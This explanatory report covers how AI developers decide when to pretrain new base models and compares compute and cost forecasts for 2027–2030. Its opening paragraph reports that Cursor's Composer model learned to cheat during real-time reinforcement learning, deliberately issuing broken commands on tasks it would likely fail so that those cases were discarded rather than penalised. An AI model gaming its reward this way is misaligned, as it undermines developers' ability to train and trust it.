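Cursor also trains its Composer model on customers' interactions with it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and puts it into service. In a trial with Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the customer's code 2.3 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1 per cent. The model also found ways to cheat, such as deliberately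 issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor was discarding those cases instead of penalising them. Cursor's plans include learning from much longer tasks and tailoring models to particular organisations.

The biggest developers disclose less, but the European Commission now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which includes whether a model derives from an earlier one. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, and names seven later models based on it, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates those two to February and May 2026. Google gives January 2025 as Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff, so it was still releasing models built on that base about 16 months after that date,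 though it may have added newer data. Google does not explain how it made the smaller Flash models, but distillation would fit its description of them.

OpenAI appears to start from scratch more often. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that this model, too, is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) says the same of GPT-5.5. Previously, there was only weak outside evidence that GPT-5.2 had a new base. Counting GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have introduced new bases in December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026, four or five months apart. The summaries do not give compute, so these bases may not all be new generations, and a new network trained by distillation might also not count as a modification. Coverage is also incomplete. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list kept by the AI Accountability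 Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models for which the lab could find no summary.

### What forces a fresh start, and what it costs

A change of architecture is the strongest reason to train a new model from scratch, because weights are specific to the architecture they were trained in. Surgery on a trained network can preserve its behaviour through modest changes, but not through a wholly new arrangement of layers. A much larger size is nearly as strong a reason, because there is no proven method of growing a frontier model. A new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens differently, disrupts at least the input and output layers.

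Data is a weaker constraint. A developer can add material and rebalance the mixture with replay, but cannot cleanly remove what a model learned from text that later proves to be poor, contaminated or unlawful to use. A change of number format is seldom enough reason to start again. Newer chips work fastest with less precise numbers, and a developer can usually round existing weights. Cursor continued training another company's model in an 8-bit format on its own cluster. But rounding slightly changes every weight, and the results of Springer and colleagues suggest that a heavily trained model may tolerate this less well. A developer that changes chips, format and architecture together has little reason to keep the old weights.

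How much a fresh start wastes depends on how fast everything else improves. Suppose a developer's runs grow by a factor g each year, and better methods make new compute a times more valuable each year. A run that is t years old, carried into the next one, would add to it only the fraction

1 ÷ (a × g)^t

because the next run is g^t times as large and each unit of its compute is worth a^t times as much. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of a = 3.

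| Age of the old run | Compute growing 5-fold a year | Compute growing 2.5-fold a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 37% | 58% |
| 1 year | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 2% | 11% |

At the recent pace of growth, discarding a year-old run costs about 7 per cent as much as the next run. If the next run costs $10 billion, that is $700 million, which a better architecture could easily repay. This assumes that none of the new methods can improve the old weights. If some can, the old run keeps more of its value, though any difficulty in training the old network further reduces that value.

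If rising costs slow the growth of compute, each old run's compute remains a larger share of what the next run could use, and continuing from the old model becomes more attractive. Developers might then keep one base model for longer and extend it, as DeepSeek did with V3. Faster algorithmic progress favors starting again, since the best new methods often need a new network.

### How a large step can hide behind small releases

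A developer might pretrain a new base model every 18 months, each with ten times the compute of the last, and release an update every month. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, better algorithms would add about 0.025 points a month, while each new base model would add 0.39 points at once, about as much as 16 months of those updates. Users would notice that jump if it reached them in a single release.

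A new base model often does not produce a visible jump in test scores. It needs its own post-training data and experiments, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5, so its first version may barely beat an older model that has had a year of refinement. If that version delivers a quarter of the total gain and the next six share the rest, no monthly release improves by more than about 0.12 points. The developer can also keep the large model for internal use and sell smaller ones distilled from it, so the public never sees the full jump directly. In these cases, a later knowledge cut-off, a new price or, in Europe, the entry on model dependencies in a training summary would reveal a new generation sooner than test scores.

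## Forecasts for 2027 to 2030 compared

GPT-6 Astra's pretraining took roughly 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Forecasts for the largest run of 2030 range from about 40 times to more than 1,000 times the size of this year's largest.

Most of the forecasts predict the size or price of the largest run in a given year, but not how long each company waits between generations. Only AI 2027 gives dates for successive runs at one company. For the other forecasts, the steps below are inferred from the growth rate g, using step = g^T. T is always 18 months, the time between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so that the steps are comparable.

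### Extending the trend

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each of several possible limits would allow in 2030.

| Limit | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run allowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
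| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips available for training | 20 million to 400 million H100s' worth | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the cluster | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits the size of a training run because a training step cannot finish until signals have passed through every layer in order, and one step can usefully process only so much data. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in training compute by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

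Epoch AI's power estimate for a 2030 training run starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times longer, so power would rise about 200-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. Tripling Llama's 72 days gives about seven months, but in Epoch AI's example of a 5-gigawatt campus the run takes more than 300 days. A developer with one such campus could therefore finish only about one of these runs a year, though Epoch AI does not draw that conclusion.

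The New Carlisle campus passed one gigawatt in 2026, reaching the bottom of the 2030 forecast range for a single campus four years early. The top of the range is still far off, since Hyperion should have about 1.6 gigawatts in 2028. Fourfold annual growth implies an eightfold increase over 18 months.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, again extrapolates the trend and looks for reasons it might break, but finds none that would clearly do so before 2030. On that trend, training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and the largest run reaches about 10^29 FLOP on a cluster that costs about $200 billion. Epoch AI says that run would use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models when the report appeared, but 10^29 FLOP is only 200 times its own estimate for Grok 4.

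The report puts the cost of developing one model at "billions of dollars". Multiplying Grok 4's $490 million cost by 200, and allowing for chips that improve by a factor of 1.35 to 1.49 a year, gives a more specific estimate of $16 billion to $25 billion at the start of 2030. The depreciation method of Cottier and colleagues gives $21 billion for a four-month run on a $200 billion cluster.

A training run of 10^29 FLOP now looks harder to reach on time. It would take 125 times as much compute as Astra, so compute would have to grow 4.3-fold a year to get there by the start of 2030, or threefold a year to get there by the end. OpenAI's largest runs grew only 2.8-fold a year between GPT-4 and Astra, and at that rate they would reach 10^29 FLOP in spring 2031. The shortfall may be smaller, because the Astra figure leaves out post-training and other developers may have trained something larger.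 Epoch AI has not lowered its trend. Its November 2026 dashboard has compute growing fivefold a year and cost 3.5-fold, whereas the 2025 report had cost growing two- to threefold.

If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, frontier runs 18 months apart would differ in compute by a factor of 8 to 11, but the increase in pretraining could be smaller. Epoch AI thought that developers might use up public text before 2027 and then rely more on synthetic data and post-training. If post-training took up half of a 10^29 FLOP run, pretraining would use only 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI also saw signs that the length of frontier runs had settled at around two months. If so, nearly all further growth in compute has to come from more and better chips.

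### Many models above a fixed line, few near the top

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will pass a given compute threshold, rather than just the size of the largest. For each future year, it estimates the size of the largest run from investment in the training cluster, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then spreads that year's other models across smaller sizes, in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counts those above the threshold. It includes only "notable" models, such as widely cited or widely used ones.

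Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Price of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

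The first two rows grow quickly because their threshold is fixed while the frontier advances. In mid-2025, 10^26 FLOP was a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4 and cost about $100 million at the same price per FLOP. If the largest run reaches 10^29 FLOP, the threshold will be a thousandth of the frontier, and passing it will cost perhaps $16 million to $25 million, which dozens of companies could afford. The last row measures models against the largest run, so its threshold rises every year. At the median growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, a record-setting model drops below a tenth of the frontier after about 18 months.

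Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model, and the projection is closer to a count of base models than of releases. It does not give numbers for each company, but if six developers shared the 11 models of the median case, each would train nearly two a year. In the conservative case, Epoch AI assumes that only one or two developers keep investing at the frontier, which makes 1.5 to 3 models a year each. Large runs become rare in that case because companies drop out, while those that remain train as often as before. Any run at least a tenth the size of the largest qualifies, so some of these models would be too small to count as new generations.

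Epoch AI's median cluster price is lower than the trend alone would give, because Epoch reduced its investment figures after finding that all the projected runs together would need an unreasonably large amount of power in 2030. The conservative scenario already looks low on investment, since Colossus 2 and New Carlisle each cost more than $30 billion. However, those prices include buildings and power equipment, and no developer is known to have used an entire site of that size for one run.

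### Forecasts in dollars

In April 2024, Dario Amodei expected a training run costing close to $1 billion that year and runs of up to $10 billion within the next two years. GPT-4.5, the most expensive run of 2024 that outsiders know about, cost less than half of what he expected for that year. A $10 billion run was out of reach in 2025, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI spent that much on all its research compute.

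GPT-6 Astra may have reached the first figure, $1 billion, two years late. AI 2027 puts the power needed for each Blackwell chip at 1.7 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 would need 170 megawatts and cost about $6.5 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. A 90-day run would use up about $510 million of the cluster's value. Astra therefore cost $1 billion only if its post-training cost about as much as its pretraining, or if OpenAI used many more than 100,000 chips. The $10 billion forecast was too low as an estimate of what developers would pay for a cluster.

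Amodei's figures imply that the cost of a run grows 3.2-fold a year. With the compute chips provide per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year, the compute used in a run would grow about 4.7-fold a year, or 10-fold every 18 months.

In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), Satoshi Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, focuses mainly on memory prices. He reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Memory now makes up 40 to 50 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's parts. New factories will not add much supply until 2027 and 2028, and the head of the memory maker SK hynix has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

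Matsuoka assumes that compute for the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year from a $1.5 billion run in 2026. The cost per FLOP falls by 25 per cent a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and by only 10 per cent a year if the shortage continues. The 2030 run then costs

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)^4 ≈ $18 billion, or $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.9)^4 ≈ $38 billion

An 18-month gap between runs would bring only a fourfold step, and a tenfold step would take two and a half years. Matsuoka does not discuss how often developers will train, but he expects the cost of matching the previous frontier, by post-training and distilling open models, to fall towards $5 million by 2030. Companies that sell frontier models would then have to recover $18 billion or more from the minority of customers who need the best models. At Anthropic's gross margin of 85 per cent, an $18 billion run needs $21 billion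 of revenue, and a $38 billion run needs $45 billion. Cheap copies would give developers a reason to train more often, because an old model would earn money for less time, but also a reason to train less often, because a new one could earn less.

Matsuoka also doubts that all the planned capacity will pay for itself. For that to happen, demand for generated text would have to roughly double every year for four years. He considers the data centres due in 2028 and 2029 most at risk. Developers would need them for the largest training runs of 2029 and 2030. He gives a 25 per cent probability to a crash in which AI becomes a cheap commodity.

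A Deutsche Bank research note of October 2026 gives a much larger figure, $900 billion, for the present cost of the hardware needed to train a model with human-level general ability. According to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a Chinese news summary, the bank assumes that this training takes 10^30 FLOP. Completing it in four months would take about 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts. The run would use up only part of the hardware's value. If costs keep falling on trend, the bank expects the hardware to cost $200 billion by 2030 and a single run about $20 billion. The depreciation formula gives almost the same figure for the run, $21 billion.

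The 10^30 figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody knows how much compute such a model would need. It also seems to rely on low-precision arithmetic. Each chip would have to complete about 1.2 × 10^16 useful operations a second, twice the peak 16-bit speed that AI 2027 projected for Rubin. At 40 per cent of that 16-bit speed, the same cluster would do about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in four months, which is Epoch AI's 2024 figure. The bank may therefore be describing a run of about the same size in different units. In *生存还是毁灭？*, 张 traces the bank's scenario to what Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, calls the San Francisco consensus, the belief that larger models and self-improving AI will bring superintelligence around 2030.

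### If AI speeds up research, or compute slows down

AI 2027's compute forecast, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, follows one imaginary leading company. The world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year, and the company's share of it rises until its own compute is growing 3.4-fold a year. Dean projects these runs:

| Run | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) | Step | Time since the previous run ended |
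|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10^27 | – | – |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 times | 9 months |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 | 5 times | 13 months |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | Adds 10^28 | 1.5 times | 5 months |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | Adds 10^28 | 1.3 times | 4 months |

The steps in the last two rows count all the compute that has gone into the model since Agent-2 began. The company does no large pretraining run in 2027. It keeps post-training the model it pretrained in 2026 and uses new versions as they become ready. Training runs take up 40 per cent of its compute in 2024 and 20 per cent in late 2027. Pretraining's share of that falls from 60 per cent to 5, so it goes from 24 per cent of the company's compute to 1 per cent. The amount of training stays roughly level during 2027 while the company's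 compute doubles.

This change has causes other than cost. Dean expects AI systems to do much of the research by then, leaving the company with plenty of researchers but too few chips for their experiments. He also thinks the company would hesitate to copy the model's weights to more data centres, for fear of theft. Faster algorithmic progress could be another reason, because a long pretraining run would be out of date before it finished. By the formula of Sevilla and colleagues, the best length for a run would drop from 8.6 months to about two and a half if AI made algorithms improve four times as fast, and to about one month if they improved ten times as fast.

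Revenue and compute spending have roughly matched this forecast. Dean expected the leading company to earn $45 billion in 2026 and to spend $40 billion on compute. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year. Training runs, however, have been smaller than forecast. Dean expected Agent-1 to finish training by February 2026 with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which came out seven months after that date.

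A likely explanation is the share of compute that goes to training runs. Dean assumed 40 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, while the final runs of released models took only about 7 per cent of the company's compute spending that year. Using 7 per cent would reduce Agent-1 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Astra. The match is partly luck, since Dean's 40 per cent includes attempts at larger models that OpenAI never released, but it shows how heavily the forecast depends on one uncertain input.

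Slower growth in compute is the subject of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues describe it with two equations:

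Y = F(A × C)

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Y is the time horizon, C the compute used for training, A the quality of the algorithms and E the compute used for experiments. λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β is how quickly further progress gets harder. If C and E both grow in step with total research compute, and the horizon and research compute have each grown at a steady rate, then

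growth of Y = c × growth of research compute

where c is a constant. When growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share the same algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within them. The test covered only two families, and the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models.

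One projection is based on OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows on trend until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI system that can do a month-long task half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For a system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the delay would be about seven years.

Progress since then has been faster than the old trend. 新浪网 reports that METR's latest time horizon is 16 hours, up from 4 minutes for GPT-4, a doubling about every five and a half months. At that pace the horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in 2028, around when the projected slowdown begins. The theory would then matter mainly for progress after that point.

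Whitfill and colleagues do not discuss the gaps between training runs or the increase in compute from one run to the next. If compute growth of fivefold a year halved on a logarithmic scale, it would become 2.2-fold, and the increase over 18 months would fall from 11-fold to about threefold. A developer that wanted a tenfold increase would have to wait nearly three years instead of 17 months. In the theory of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, so a developer would also gain less by waiting for better methods. Halving the rate of algorithmic progress in the formula of Sevilla and colleagues raises the best length for a run from 8.6 months to 14. Such a slowdown would favour both longer runs and longer gaps between them.

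### The forecasts side by side

An asterisk marks figures that the forecasters did not give and that follow from their other numbers.

| Forecast | Yearly growth in compute per run | Largest run, cost and date | Step over 18 months | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2024 | 4.7-fold* | $10 billion by 2026 | 10 times* | Spending per run rises tenfold in two years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 4-fold | 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 | 8 times* | Investors pay for what is technically possible |
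| AI 2027, April 2025 | About 5-fold* to early 2027, then much slower | 2 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2027, $11 billion to $15 billion* | Dated runs: 4 to 5 times every 9 to 13 months, then 1.3 to 1.5 times every 4 to 5 months | AI takes over research in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, May 2025, median | 4.6-fold | $200 billion cluster in 2030 | 10 times* | Number of near-frontier models grows 11 per cent a year |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | 4- to 5-fold | 10^29 FLOP by 2030, $16 billion to $25 billion* | 8 to 11 times* | Developers' revenue keeps growing about threefold a year |
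| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | On trend to about 2028, then slower | None given | 11 times, then about 3 if growth halves* | Compute for experiments limits progress |
| Matsuoka, July 2026 | 2.5-fold | $18 billion or $38 billion in 2030 | 4 times* | Memory stays expensive until 2028 or 2030 |
| Deutsche Bank, October 2026 | 3.6- to 5.2-fold* | 10^30 FLOP by 2030, about $20 billion | 7 to 12 times* | Human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP |

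Three of the forecasts put the cost of the largest run in 2030 at around $20 billion, but the runs they forecast are different. Matsuoka's would be about 40 times the size of this year's largest, while Epoch AI's would be 125 times the size of Astra. Their costs are similar partly because Matsuoka starts from $1.5 billion in 2026 and the Epoch AI calculation starts from $490 million in 2025.

### Where the disagreement comes from

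In Matsuoka's formula, the growth rate of compute affects the cost of the 2030 run far more than the price of memory does. The memory shortage roughly doubles that cost. Raising compute growth from 2.5-fold to fourfold, with normal memory prices, multiplies it by 6.6, to about $120 billion, and fivefold growth would bring it to nearly $300 billion. Matsuoka does not explain why he chose 2.5, which is also the rate at which the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing. The consultancy Deloitte also thinks demand for training compute is growing more slowly than in 2023 and 2024, but gives no figure for the new rate.

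Epoch AI's faster rate requires the largest run to take up a growing share of the world's chips. In September 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity while it was under way, and Epoch AI expected that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. If runs grew four- to fivefold a year without getting longer, one run would occupy 27 to 70 per cent of the world's AI compute by the start of 2030. If capacity tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the share would be 9 to 22 per cent. Longer runs would lower it further. The forecast is therefore much more plausible if chip production speeds up or runs last six months or more. Edelman and Ho's delays would make the forecast less plausible, since they put off a trillion-dollar cluster by about five years.

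The forecasters also disagree about what will compete with training for chips. Epoch AI argues that serving customers will not crowd out training, because a better-trained model needs less computing to give an equally good answer. In its example, a developer that uses 100 units of compute for serving and 1 for training could get the same quality from 10 units of each, which cuts the total from 101 to 20. This argument does not cover research experiments, which take chips from training in AI 2027, whereas Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments and training runs grow in proportion.

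Some of the apparent disagreement comes from units and definitions. Nesov's estimate for 2030 is also 10^29 FLOP, but in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes it about half of Epoch AI's figure. AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as an existing model with further post-training, so Epoch AI's count of models would leave it out because it has no new base. If developers did what Dean describes, the largest training run could stop growing in 2027 while models kept improving, and a forecast based on the size of new runs would show no progress.
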